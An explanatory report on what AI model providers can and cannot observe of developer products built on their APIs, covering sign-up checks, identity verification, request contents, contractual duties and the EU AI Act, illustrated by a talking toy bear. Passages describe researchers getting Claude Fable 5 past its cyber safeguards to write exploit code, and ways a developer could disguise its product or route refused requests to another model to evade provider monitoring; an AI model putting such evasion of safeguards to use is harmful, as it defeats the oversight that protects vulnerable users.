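# What AI model providers can and cannot see of the products built on their models

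## The model provider, the developer and the user

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them. Other firms buy that access and build the models into their own products, from bank software and legal research tools to companion apps and talking toys. People who use these products often do not know whose model produces the answers, and the company that runs the model usually does not know who they are. That company still sets rules for what its customers may build, and it needs some way to check whether they follow those rules.

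Suppose a five-year-old presses the paw of a toy bear and asks why the moon follows the car. The bear records the question and sends the recording over a wireless link to the toy maker's server. The server turns the speech into text and adds the toy maker's instructions, which give the bear's name, how it should talk, which subjects to avoid and perhaps the age of the children it is for. It then sends the text and instructions to another company, which runs a language model. The model generates an answer, which travels back through the toy maker's server to the bear and plays through its speaker.

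The company that runs the model is the model provider. The toy maker is the developer, the firm or person that builds a product on a provider's model, and is usually the provider's customer. The child is the end user. The developer's software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an API (application programming interface). Each request normally includes the system prompt, which contains the toy maker's standing instructions. In introducing the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, Anthropic distinguishes the same three parties: itself, the "operators" who build on its API, and the end users. The provider may have no contract with the child. xAI, which makes the Grok models, states in its customer agreement that the sale creates no "direct contractual relationship" between xAI and its customer's end users.

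A provider can check on the toy maker at several points. When the toy maker signs up, the provider can ask for proof of identity and a description of the business. Banks call this know-your-customer (KYC) work, which means establishing who a customer is, what its business is, and whether its conduct fits that business. Once requests arrive, the provider can run classifiers, which are automated systems that label a request or answer as harmless or as a possible violation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company's classifiers are Claude models, prompted or specially trained to detect particular types of violation while the main conversation continues.

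Providers mostly enforce their rules reactively. A developer needs no approval before launch, and the provider acts against it once it has detected a violation or received a report of one. According to OpenAI's guide to its safety checks for GPT-5, a customer whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold usually gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, typically for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's access to the model.

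OpenAI used to review developers' applications before launch. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), it stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application for review in October 2022. In November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it stopped requiring them to register their applications and turned to monitoring. Under the rules in force since 20 November 2026, OpenAI requires prior approval for reselling direct access to its models and for using them for national security or law enforcement, but not for building a model into a toy bear.

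The bear is also a high-vulnerability deployment, meaning a product whose likely users are easily harmed and poorly placed to complain. A product for people in a mental-health crisis is another example. Reactive enforcement starts when somebody notices a violation, and a five-year-old is unlikely to report one to the model provider.

### Three things a provider might want to know

To oversee the bear, the provider would need to know who the customer is, what the product is for, and what happened to the end user. Company records, identity documents and payment details can establish who the customer is. The customer's own description, the system prompt, the product on sale and the typical requests can show what the product is for. A conversation rarely shows what somebody did after it ended, so to learn what happened to the end user, the provider would need complaints, accounts from parents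 or doctors, or the developer's records.

A provider can know who a developer is and what its product is for without knowing who is using the product or how its answers affect them. Suppose an established company with a valid credit card builds a talking toy on the model, and its system prompt states truthfully that the listener is between four and seven years old. The provider then has a good idea who the customer is and what the product is for, but it still cannot tell whether an answer about strangers at the door reassured the child, frightened her, or went unheard. A classifier may also flag an ugly exchange while the provider has no way of knowing whether the speaker was a child, a parent trying out the toy, or an engineer testing it before it went on sale.

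### A provider's own app and a product built on the API

Providers also run their own products, where they have far more information about users. OpenAI, for example, operates ChatGPT's sign-up page, accounts, settings, history and model, so it can estimate a user's age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company looks at how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. If an account probably belongs to someone under 18, or if OpenAI is unsure, ChatGPT restricts content such as romantic role play and depictions of self-harm. Adults who are wrongly restricted can regain full access by taking a selfie through Persona, an identity-verification service. Parents can set quiet hours for a teenager's account and be notified if the system detects signs of acute distress.

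Hardly any of this would work for the bear. The child has no ChatGPT account, so OpenAI has no account history or stated age. The toy maker's server sends the requests, so the playtimes of every child with a bear reach OpenAI as one stream under the toy maker's account. OpenAI also has no screen on which to offer a selfie check and no parent's address for alerts.

A developer can separate its requests by end user by attaching a "safety identifier", a scrambled code that stays the same for each user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these codes for products where individuals interact with a model, but does not require them. The codes would let OpenAI see that two alarming requests came from the same bear, but not that the speaker was five. Under a heading on knowing your customer, the guidance also advises developers to make their own customers register and log in, and to consider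 asking them for a credit card or an identity card.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) lists what the company collects from paying developers through the API. Google logs prompts and responses for a limited time to detect violations. It also collects account information, billing history, the length of each prompt and response, safety-filter triggers and technical details that may include IP addresses. Much of this information describes the developer. If the bear's requests all pass through the toy maker's server, Google records the server's IP address and the toy maker's billing history.

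Some of the difference between an app and an API product comes from what providers choose to do. Anthropic said in 2025 that it compares images uploaded to its own products with databases of known child sexual abuse material, and it suggests that developers whose users upload images set up such detection on their own systems. OpenAI states in its guide to API data that it scans image and file inputs for such material when developers submit them. A provider can examine whatever passes through its machines, but not the parent's email address, the age on the box or the complaint in the toy maker's inbox, because the toy maker never sends them.

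Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* says that the company's own consumer services are for adults only, but that developers may build products for minors on Claude. A ten-year-old is therefore not allowed to use the Claude app, where Anthropic could look for signs of her age, but may talk to Claude through another company's homework helper, where Anthropic can see much less.

### Duties that providers pass to developers

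Providers deal with this gap largely by contract. Anthropic tells developers that because they control a product's design, user base and content flows, they are "best positioned to address risks specific to your deployment". This argument has considerable merit, since the toy maker chose the age range, wrote the system prompt, and can put a filter between the model and the speaker. But a two-person start-up has the same control over its product as a large toy company, and that control does not make a firm willing to protect children or competent to do so.

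Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, the customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what end users do through its application. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* repeats this point for the laws against child sexual abuse, and suggests that developers of riskier products carry out their own risk assessments before launch. When customers arrange for OpenAI to keep less of their data, OpenAI also makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

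The three companies have different rules on products for minors. Google forbids developers to use the Gemini API in any service that is "likely to be accessed by individuals under the age of 18", so the bear is not allowed. OpenAI permits products for young people but prohibits particular harms, among them "exposing minors to age-inappropriate content", promoting unhealthy dieting, and sexual or violent role play involving minors. A published version of OpenAI's business terms also bars customers from sending it "any personal information of children under 13". If the five-year-old tells the bear her full name and her street, the toy maker would seem to be in breach unless its server removes those details before they reach OpenAI. OpenAI also offers a free moderation tool and, since March 2026, teen-safety policies that developers can adapt for their own products.

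Anthropic permits products for minors too, and relies on the developer to set up the safeguards. In its guidelines for organisations serving minors, it suggests age verification, content filtering, monitoring and reporting systems, and guidance for the children. It may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which it describes as helpful but "not infallible". Developers must follow children's privacy law and tell users they are talking to an AI.

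The enforcement clause in these guidelines is weaker than the list of safeguards. Anthropic promises periodic audits but gives no timetable. If a developer has "a high violation rate" and has not adopted the safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to adopt them, and may suspend the account if it refuses or if the violations continue. The guidelines give no figure for a high rate. More importantly, Anthropic can only count the violations it finds. A toy that misleads or unsettles children without triggering a classifier would have a low recorded violation rate, and its maker could go without age checks for a long time before Anthropic had reason to ask about them.

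The main safeguard for decisions with serious consequences is a human reviewer. OpenAI prohibits "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", in fields including credit, insurance, employment and medicine. It also prohibits tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Google is stricter about medicine and bars developers from using its API in clinical practice or to provide medical advice.

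Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person with the authority to change a high-risk recommendation to "meaningfully review" it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The individual affected must also be told that AI produced the recommendation. A bank that uses Claude to approve or refuse loans therefore needs a qualified reviewer and has to inform the applicant. Some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, are exempt. In August 2025 Anthropic said that the high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. The current wording covers anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation about an individual, so it appears to apply to a lender's back office as well.

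Anthropic cannot tell from its records whether the bank complies, because the review takes place inside the bank, after the API has returned the answer. A loan recommendation looks the same in those records whether a credit officer spends twenty minutes on it or the bank's software carries it out at once.

Mental health raises a different difficulty, because the rule depends on what the product is for. Anthropic counts assessing, diagnosing or treating a mental health condition as high-risk, but exempts wellness content such as education about sleep and stress. A developer can in good faith build a stress coach that qualifies for the exemption, and a user may well still come to it to talk about suicide.

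### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

Contracts let a provider decide how much to pass on. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, fixes part of the division by statute, though its terms can confuse newcomers. Under the Act, the company that puts a general-purpose model on the market is the provider of that model. A company that builds the model into a system and sells it under its own name, as the toy maker does, is the provider of the AI system. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system in a professional capacity, so a nursery that buys a bear for its playroom is a deployer, as is a bank that runs a credit-scoring tool, but parents at home are not.

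Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a general-purpose model mainly has to provide documentation. Article 53 requires it to keep technical records, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training material, and give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Makers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

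Duties for a particular product fall mostly on the firm that builds it and the firm that uses it. If a system counts as high-risk, its provider must manage the risks, design it so that people can oversee it, put it through a conformity assessment before sale, and monitor it afterwards. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and report serious incidents. Under Article 25, a firm that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the system provider's duties.

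An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

They may not apply to the bear even then. The 2024 text lists toys among its products, but an AI toy counts as high-risk only if toy law requires an outside body to assess it and either the AI is a safety component or the toy itself is the AI system. The list of high-risk purposes does not include general companion chatbots. Two broader rules do apply to such products: a ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in ways likely to cause significant harm, and a duty to make clear to people that they are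 dealing with an AI.

The Act also leaves a gap in the model provider's information. Article 53 requires the model provider to give information to the toy maker. When a high-risk system causes a serious incident, the deployer must tell the system's provider and the authorities, and the system's provider must also report to the authorities. Neither has a general duty to tell the model provider. If the model poses systemic risk, the model provider must still track and report serious incidents, though it may first hear of one from a journalist.

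## Checking who the customer is and what it plans to build

Developers must give a provider some information before they can send their first request, so sign-up is an obvious time to ask who they are and what they plan to build. Most providers ask very little. Possible checks range from asking for an email address to requiring a physical security key, and the more demanding ones tend to reveal much more about the person using the account than about the product.

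### An email address and a credit card

In the simplest check, the provider asks the customer for an email address and a payment card, and to tick a box accepting the terms. This shows that somebody reads the inbox and that the card works. A bank has probably identified the cardholder, but the provider never sees the bank's records, and the cardholder may have little to do with the firm that ends up selling the product. Almost anyone with a card the provider accepts can pass. This openness is valuable because it lets a student, for example, try out an idea the same evening without asking permission.

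The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested the sign-up process for toy makers at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic for its March 2026 report *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.* Da Costa's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that the researchers called themselves "PIRG AI Toy Inc." Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that four of the five companies asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted only basic details such as an email address and a card number. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated a talking teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

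The 15 minutes matter less than Google's failure to ask who the product was for. The simulated bear was not for sale, so it put no child at risk, and a provider might reasonably wait to review a new account until it sends significant traffic. But the applicant had "AI Toy" in its name, and Google's terms rule out any service likely to attract under-18s. PIRG also found at least five toys online that their makers claim run on Google's Gemini models. Some of those claims may be false, since a famous model helps to sell a toy, but Google could easily have asked all of these firms who their products were for.

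OpenAI replied to PIRG that its policies apply to every developer using its API, that it acts against developers who break them, and that it runs classifiers to help protect minors. These measures all start after a developer has access. They do not address the complaint of R.J. Cross, a co-author of the report, who told Landymore that if she were a provider, she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they wanted to make a product for children.

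A check this light is also poor at keeping out a banned customer. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had cut off FoloToy, whose teddy bear talked to PIRG's testers about sex and matches. When PIRG looked again for the March report, FoloToy was still advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but OpenAI insisted that the ban was still in place. FoloToy may have been lying about the model, or it may have opened a new account under another name. Requiring an email address and a card would have done little to prevent that.

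### Company records

A provider can also ask for proof that the customer is a real company. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that OpenAI may require this before a customer can use certain models or features. The applicant gives the company's legal name exactly as it appears in official records, an address, and a tax or registration number if OpenAI asks for one. OpenAI may also request documents and evidence that the applicant has authority to act for the company. It may then check all this against business registers or tax records and screen the company for risk.

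A firm that passes the check almost certainly exists, and the provider knows where to send a warning or legal papers. The evidence of authority matters because anyone can copy a company's name and number from a public register. Even so, registering a company is cheap in many countries, and the register will not show that a software consultancy plans to sell a talking toy. The check is hardest to pass for people who have no company, such as hobbyists, students and freelancers, and for start-ups still waiting for their paperwork.

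### A government ID and a selfie

OpenAI introduced identity document checks for its API in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that, at launch, an organisation could gain access to more advanced models by having someone from the organisation present a government ID. Under OpenAI's current rules, the ID must be physical, unexpired and undamaged, and OpenAI may ask for a selfie to compare with the photograph. It does not accept scans, screenshots or digital driving licences.

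Anthropic began asking some consumer accounts for ID in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* sets out requirements much like OpenAI's. An organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number, so Anthropic ties the firm to a particular person. Anthropic says it may run a check for "certain capabilities", as part of routine integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that the company did not specify which uses it meant, so a developer cannot easily tell in advance whether it will have to show ID.

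A successful check shows that a person who looked like the photograph was holding the document that day. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and that limit may do more to help it enforce its rules than knowing the person's name. A banned toy maker that wants to return to a restricted model needs a different person to verify each new account. Finding one may not be hard, since a colleague or a cousin would do, but it takes more effort than creating a new email address. If a toy company's office manager shows a passport, OpenAI learns who the manager is, but not what the company will build or who else will use the account.

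Honest people fail these checks too. OpenAI warns that nobody can manually override a result and that it will not give further details of a decision. On its developer forum, a user called ryanlldridge described submitting a screen capture instead of a photograph of the card. The settings page then showed the identity as rejected, and clicking the button to start again only brought up a message that verification was unavailable. In another thread, *Organization Verification Policy*, a developer asked whether holding a Russian passport disqualified a person regardless of where they lived. OpenAI lets people who fail keep the access they already have, so they lose the restricted models but keep their account. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a form for contacting its staff.

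### Asking what the product is for

A question about purpose is easy to add to a form. Having somebody read the answers and follow up on the odd ones takes far more work, which may be why so few providers asked PIRG anything. OpenAI does ask about a business's activities or intended use when verifying it, but PIRG found in its test that a developer can start building without reaching that stage.

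A declared purpose does not prove what an applicant will build, but the provider can compare it with how the account is later used. If a firm has declared that it summarises invoices and its software later generates bedtime stories, the provider has a reason to review the account, even if no classifier has flagged the stories. A false declaration could also give the provider a simpler reason to close the account than having to argue that a particular answer was harmful. Honest declarations would give the provider the list that Cross wanted, so it could send its child-safety guidance to the developers on it and review their accounts first.

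Some developers will dislike the question because the large providers sell apps of their own, and a start-up may not want to describe an unreleased product to a company that could copy it. Others cannot answer precisely, because they are still experimenting or because their product does many things. Purposes also change. A firm that truthfully signs up to build a museum guide for adults may find a year later that its main customers are school parties. Unless the provider asks again, its records will still describe a product for adults.

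Anthropic asked PIRG a narrower question, whether the product is for minors, which is easier to answer and act on. The maker of a toy bear for four-year-olds has to say yes or lie. The question is harder for the maker of a drawing app or a football chatbot, who may not know how many children will use it. A provider would do better to ask whether children are likely to use the product than whether the developer intends them to, since a firm can intend a product for adults even when its sales figures show that children use it.

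Whether developers answer truthfully when asked if their product is for minors presumably depends on what happens if they say yes. At Google, a yes would end the application, so a toy maker that had read the terms would have a strong reason to say no. Anthropic allows products for minors if the developer adds safeguards, so developers there have less reason to lie. The question would still be worth asking at Google, because a developer that had never read the terms would learn of the ban before spending money on a product, and there would be a written record if a developer lied.

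### Vetted access and hardware keys

Providers can ask customers hard questions, as they do in cybersecurity. The skills that help a defender find a security hole also help an attacker exploit it, so classifiers that guard against attacks also hinder defenders. Through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of its Daybreak service, OpenAI relaxes some of the blocks for security workers it has vetted.

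OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the effect with an example. A user asks for code that exploits a published software flaw, to check that a repair has worked. GPT-5.5 refuses an ordinary customer and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. It writes the exploit for an approved defender who makes the same request, because OpenAI knows more about who is asking. If the approved defender then asks to try the exploit on a live target, GPT-5.5 refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, carries out the test.

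To get in, an applicant may have to describe its organisation, its security skills, the work it wants to do and the OpenAI account it will use. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for Daybreak, individuals also need a paid plan, an identity check and, since 1 October 2026, a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard. The key is a small device holding a secret code that nobody can copy off it. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. When a user registers a key, OpenAI checks signed information from the device to confirm which model of key it is. Organisations go through a separate process. Under the May 2026 rules, they could instead attest that their own sign-in system resisted phishing (attempts to trick staff into giving up their passwords).

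A hardware key shows that whoever is signing in has the device that the approved person registered. This protects well against a thief with a stolen password, but not against an approved person who lends out the key or starts misusing their access. The key also cannot show whether the computer under test belongs to the tester. OpenAI depends on applicants' promises, the safeguards that remain switched on, and monitoring for misuse to cover these gaps.

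Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* asks applicants for details of the organisation and the person applying, a description of their security work, and an attestation that they have suitable security controls. *Real-time cyber safeguards* now describes three levels of access. Organisations that use the API may apply for any of them, but independent researchers can get only the one called Defense. For Anthropic's restricted programmes, customers must also set up a separate workspace and add the approved users to it. Some programmes have a limit on numbers, and *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* says that if an organisation exceeds it, its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit.

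These schemes come closer than any ordinary sign-up to identifying the people who actually use a model, partly because they keep the public out. According to its overview of Trusted Access, OpenAI limits the access to approved staff doing approved internal work, and forbids customers to resell it or build it into anything their own customers use. A toy maker could hardly accept that condition for the bear, but a provider could still ask about the company and its plans.

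The programme places considerable burdens even on people whom OpenAI wants to admit. It is not open in every region or to anyone under 18. Users who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account for good. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* reports that customers can no longer fully automate their use of the service through API keys, which makes it harder for security teams to run software that scans code around the clock. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the individual accounts affected and apologised, but told their owners to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

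### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government raised a question that Anthropic could not answer with any of these checks. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

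Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on both models on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and required the company to restrict access by foreign nationals, whether they were abroad or inside the United States. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched both models off for everyone.

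The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) judged that the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has often used these letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China. Just Security considered an order covering every foreign national in the world unprecedented.

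Anthropic disputed that the Amazon method had exposed anything special. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

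Anthropic could not sort Americans from foreigners because it had checked the IDs of only some users since April, and it accepts driving licences, which usually do not state the holder's nationality. Even a passport for every account holder would not have identified everyone using its models. A bank might have one account and 400 analysts, and the passport would belong to whoever in the IT department had signed the bank up. Forrester had advised firms a year earlier, in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, to set up their own process for deciding which staff may use a model and for removing them when they leave. A firm with good records of that kind might have found its foreign employees by the following week, but Anthropic had to comply on the Friday.

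Nationality was even harder to check in products built on the API. If a travel company had used Fable 5 on its website, the people typing questions might not have had an account even with the travel company, so nobody could have looked up their nationality. Anthropic also had to cut off Mythos 5 for all the partners it had chosen to receive it. It had vetted those organisations and found them trustworthy, but the vetting hadn't revealed their engineers' nationalities.

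An order like this one is an extreme test, because few rules depend on nationality and Anthropic could probably have kept many customers connected with a month's notice. But the same gap exists for any rule that depends on who the end user is, including the age rules that matter for the bear.

### Whether some customers should face more checks than others

It makes sense for providers to match their checks to the risk. A hardware key is too much to require of someone who wants to summarise invoices, and an email address is too little for a model that can break into computers. Done well, vetting can widen access as well as narrow it, because without it a provider has to apply the same blocks to a hospital's security team as to a stranger. OpenAI expects to open its cyber models to more people as identity checks and monitoring improve.

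Providers currently add checks when a skilled customer could do more harm with the model, but they hardly add any when the product's users are more vulnerable. A security researcher who wants fewer refusals must show a passport and buy a key, while PIRG's fictitious toy company needed only an email address and a card at four providers. If a customer answers yes to the question about minors, a provider that allows children's products could check company records and require a named person responsible for safety. This would delay a toy maker by some days without affecting an invoicing firm. It would not make the toy safe, but if a parent or journalist reported a problem, the provider would know which firm to call.

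Privacy is the most serious objection to going much further. An ID check collects images of the passport and face of someone who may only want to write software, and a face can't be changed after a leak the way a password can. Anthropic says that its contractor, Persona, holds the images, and that Anthropic neither copies them to its own systems nor trains models on them. This limits what Anthropic's staff can see, but it concentrates documents at Persona, which OpenAI also uses. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has flagged this concentration of identity data with vendors as a systemic concern. Checking company records carries much less of this risk, which is a good reason to prefer it when the concern is a careless toy maker rather than a hacker.

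Excluding honest developers is harder to avoid. Each extra document a provider requires shuts out some who have the wrong passport, no registered company or a damaged licence, and large firms with compliance departments will always find the forms easier than a developer working alone. Providers could reduce the harm by explaining refusals and letting a human correct them, which OpenAI currently declines to do. They could also limit the heavier checks to the products and models that need them. Developers who fail the checks can turn to alternatives such as freely downloadable models or access through a reseller, and some of those who leave will be the ones the provider most wanted to watch.

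Questions at sign-up cannot stop a developer from lying. A toy maker that wants to avoid scrutiny will declare that its product is for adults. The lie is difficult to keep up, however, because the toy maker sends its system prompt to the provider with every request. If it wants a talking bear to use words a four-year-old understands, it will probably have to mention the child's age in that prompt.

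## What a request shows, and what is lost when it comes through another company

The toy maker's system prompt reaches the provider as one field in a larger request. The provider has little information about the product beyond that request and what it learned at sign-up.

### The parts of a request

Every request carries an API key, a long secret string tied to the developer's account. The key links the request to whatever the provider learned at sign-up, but it doesn't identify the person or program using it. If an engineer at the toy maker publishes the key by accident, requests from a stranger using it will look like the toy maker's until somebody cancels the key.

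The provider can also see the network address that the request came from. For the bear, this is only the address of the toy maker's server. With OpenAI's Realtime API for live speech, however, a developer's server can create a short-lived secret for a single session. A bear that used such a secret to connect directly would give OpenAI the household's network address and the child's voice. Most adults can tell a five-year-old from a grown-up by voice within a sentence or two, but the provider doesn't get that clue if the toy maker's server turns the speech into text first.

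The developer decides most of what else a request shows. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its main API, lists only three required fields: the name of the model, a maximum length for the answer, and the conversation. Even the system prompt is optional. The choice of model and the length limit reveal little about the product. A toy maker will probably want a fast model and short answers because small children are impatient, but so will a firm that answers phone calls.

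The model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the developer normally resends the earlier turns each time, up to 100,000 messages. This helps the provider see a worrying sentence in context. But the developer can drop old turns to save money, replace them with a summary, or insert an answer that the model never gave. Developers can optionally have Anthropic store the conversation on its own servers and send only the newest turn.

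Messages can also contain images, which sometimes reveal more than the developer intended. If a homework app sends a photograph of a worksheet, the photograph may well show the child's handwriting, first name and school.

A developer can also list tools, which are functions in its own software that the model may ask to use. Each has a name, an optional description and a list of the inputs it needs. Names can suggest the kind of business, such as a shop for "refund_order" or a clinic for "check_drug_dose". A request to Anthropic can also list up to 20 outside servers that the model can use, each with a name and a web address. The address can show what kind of organization is involved, such as a hospital.

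The developer's software usually runs the tools, so the provider sees only part of what happens. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical product's work into eight stages. The user enters a prompt, and the software looks up which tools are available. It sends a combined prompt to the model, which may consult stored documents or memory and then returns a plan for using the tools. The software runs them, assembles a final prompt, gets a final answer from the model and delivers it to the user. A provider that supplies only the model is involved only when the software calls the model. It can see the model's request to unlock a door, but it will not learn whether the door opened unless the software sends back the result.

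### Codes and profiles for end users

Anthropic's API has a field called "user_id" that is much like OpenAI's safety identifier, and Anthropic may use it to help detect abuse. Both fields are optional, and neither company wants names or email addresses in them. OpenAI suggests creating the identifier by hashing the username or email address, which scrambles it in a way that is hard to reverse. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a session identifier instead, but a visitor who returns the next day may then look like a new one.

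Developers have a practical reason to send these codes. When OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has broken its rules, it can block that user's code and leave the rest of the product running. It can also send the developer a warning or deactivation notice about the code. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual code. At present it may restrict codes over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, which is unlikely to concern a toy maker.

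The codes are only as reliable as the developer's own records. OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, since a new account would normally come with a new code. A developer that wanted to hide a persistent user could generate a new code for every request, and each request would then seem to the provider to come from a different person. The codes also don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so if a product uses one API for text and another for live speech, the developer has to send the same code to both.

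Anthropic also lets developers register a profile for each end customer and attach it to that customer's requests. According to Anthropic's *Create User Profile*, the profile can include a name, the customer's account status, country, type and sign-up date, the developer's own reference for them, and hashed versions of their name and email address. There is no field for age, although a developer could enter it in the free-form notes. All of this is optional, and Anthropic's *User Profiles* states that the company does not verify the details.

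Anthropic also lets a developer create a link that sends its customer to a verification portal, and a profile can record whether the customer has approval for a restricted programme. The sample profile in Anthropic's documentation is for a business with active approval for cybersecurity work. A similar entry could record that a toy maker had confirmed a parent's consent or a child's age band, but Anthropic's list of standard details includes neither.

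### A toy maker's request, with and without the child

Suppose the toy maker calls its bear Bramble and writes this system prompt:

> You are Bramble, a cuddly bear who loves honey and stars. You are talking to a child aged 4 to 7. Use short sentences and easy words. Never talk about weapons, drugs, sex or death. If the child is sad or hurt, tell them to find a grown-up. Keep every answer under 40 words.

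The request also lists two tools, "play_lullaby" and "dim_night_light", and includes the child's question about why the moon is following the car. Anyone at the provider who read this would know what the product was for. They would also learn that its maker had considered which subjects to forbid and what the bear should do if a child is hurt. They might notice that the prompt doesn't tell the bear what to do if a child reveals that the grown-up is the one hurting them.

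Now suppose the toy maker has read a provider's ban on products for under-18s and decides to keep quiet. It renames the tools "audio_3" and "led_low", leaves out their descriptions and rewrites the prompt:

> You are Bramble, a cheerful bear who loves honey and stars. Use short sentences and common words. Never talk about weapons, drugs, sex or death. If the listener is upset, suggest that they talk to somebody they trust. Keep every answer under 40 words, because a speaker will read it aloud.

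The prompt no longer mentions children, but a reader would still suspect that the product was for them because the character is a bear, the vocabulary is small, and the answers come out of a speaker. The children's words are harder to disguise. Over a week, they might mention a teacher, a wobbly tooth and a little brother who bites. A child asked her age might say "this many" and hold up her fingers, although the bear has no camera to see them.

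Each clue has an innocent explanation. A talking bear might comfort people with dementia, help adults practise English, or be a joke present. A single request would be weak evidence, and a provider that banned every talking-bear product would do a lot of harm to honest firms. A few hundred requests from the same account would be much stronger evidence, if the provider looked at them together. Even then, the sensible first step would be to email the developer and ask who uses the product. Asking requires far less evidence than closing an account.

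A determined toy maker could hide more. It could send the provider a plain factual question about the moon, without mentioning the bear, and have a small model on its own server rewrite the answer in Bramble's voice. The provider would then see something like a general-knowledge quiz. The extra step costs money and makes the child wait longer, so a firm that is merely careless probably wouldn't do it.

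A provider can also mistake other requests for those of a real product. A novelist drafting a scene with a talking toy, or a teacher preparing a lesson, might send a prompt very like Bramble's. PIRG's test chatbots would also have looked much like a real product.

### What the provider doesn't receive

No field in the request contains the end user's verified age. The child may tell the bear she is five, and the toy maker may say in the system prompt that its users are between four and seven, but the provider cannot check either statement from the request.

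The request also doesn't include the product's name or packaging. A developer may give the model a character's name, but the product may be sold under a different one. Someone at the provider could often find the product's name and packaging in ten minutes with a search engine, as long as the account was in the toy maker's name.

The provider also doesn't know what happens to an answer after sending it. OpenAI lets developers build their own filters, and according to Futurism's *Toys With Emotions*, FoloToy told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters. If such a filter works, the provider's records may contain an alarming answer that no child heard. The toy maker's software could also add an advertisement to a harmless answer before the bear reads it out, and the provider's records would not show the addition.

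Many products use more than one model. FoloToy's chief executive told NBC News that its toys ran partly on GPT-5, according to the blog post *AI toys for kids* (2025). A provider that examined every request it received from such a product would still see only some of the conversations. It might miss the worst ones, because when its model refuses a request, the developer's software can send the same words to a less strict model from another company. The first provider would then have a record of the refusal but not of the answer the user received.

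If the child tells Bramble that her tummy hurts and no further requests arrive, the provider cannot tell whether she has gone to find her mother or the battery has run out.

### The Alilo rabbit

All of this assumes that the provider can tell whose product it is dealing with, which OpenAI had trouble doing in December 2025. Alilo, which makes a talking toy rabbit, had stated on the toy's packaging and in its manual that it used ChatGPT. *AI toys for kids* records that when NBC News asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that Alilo was not a customer. OpenAI was investigating and would act if Alilo was using its services in breach of its terms.

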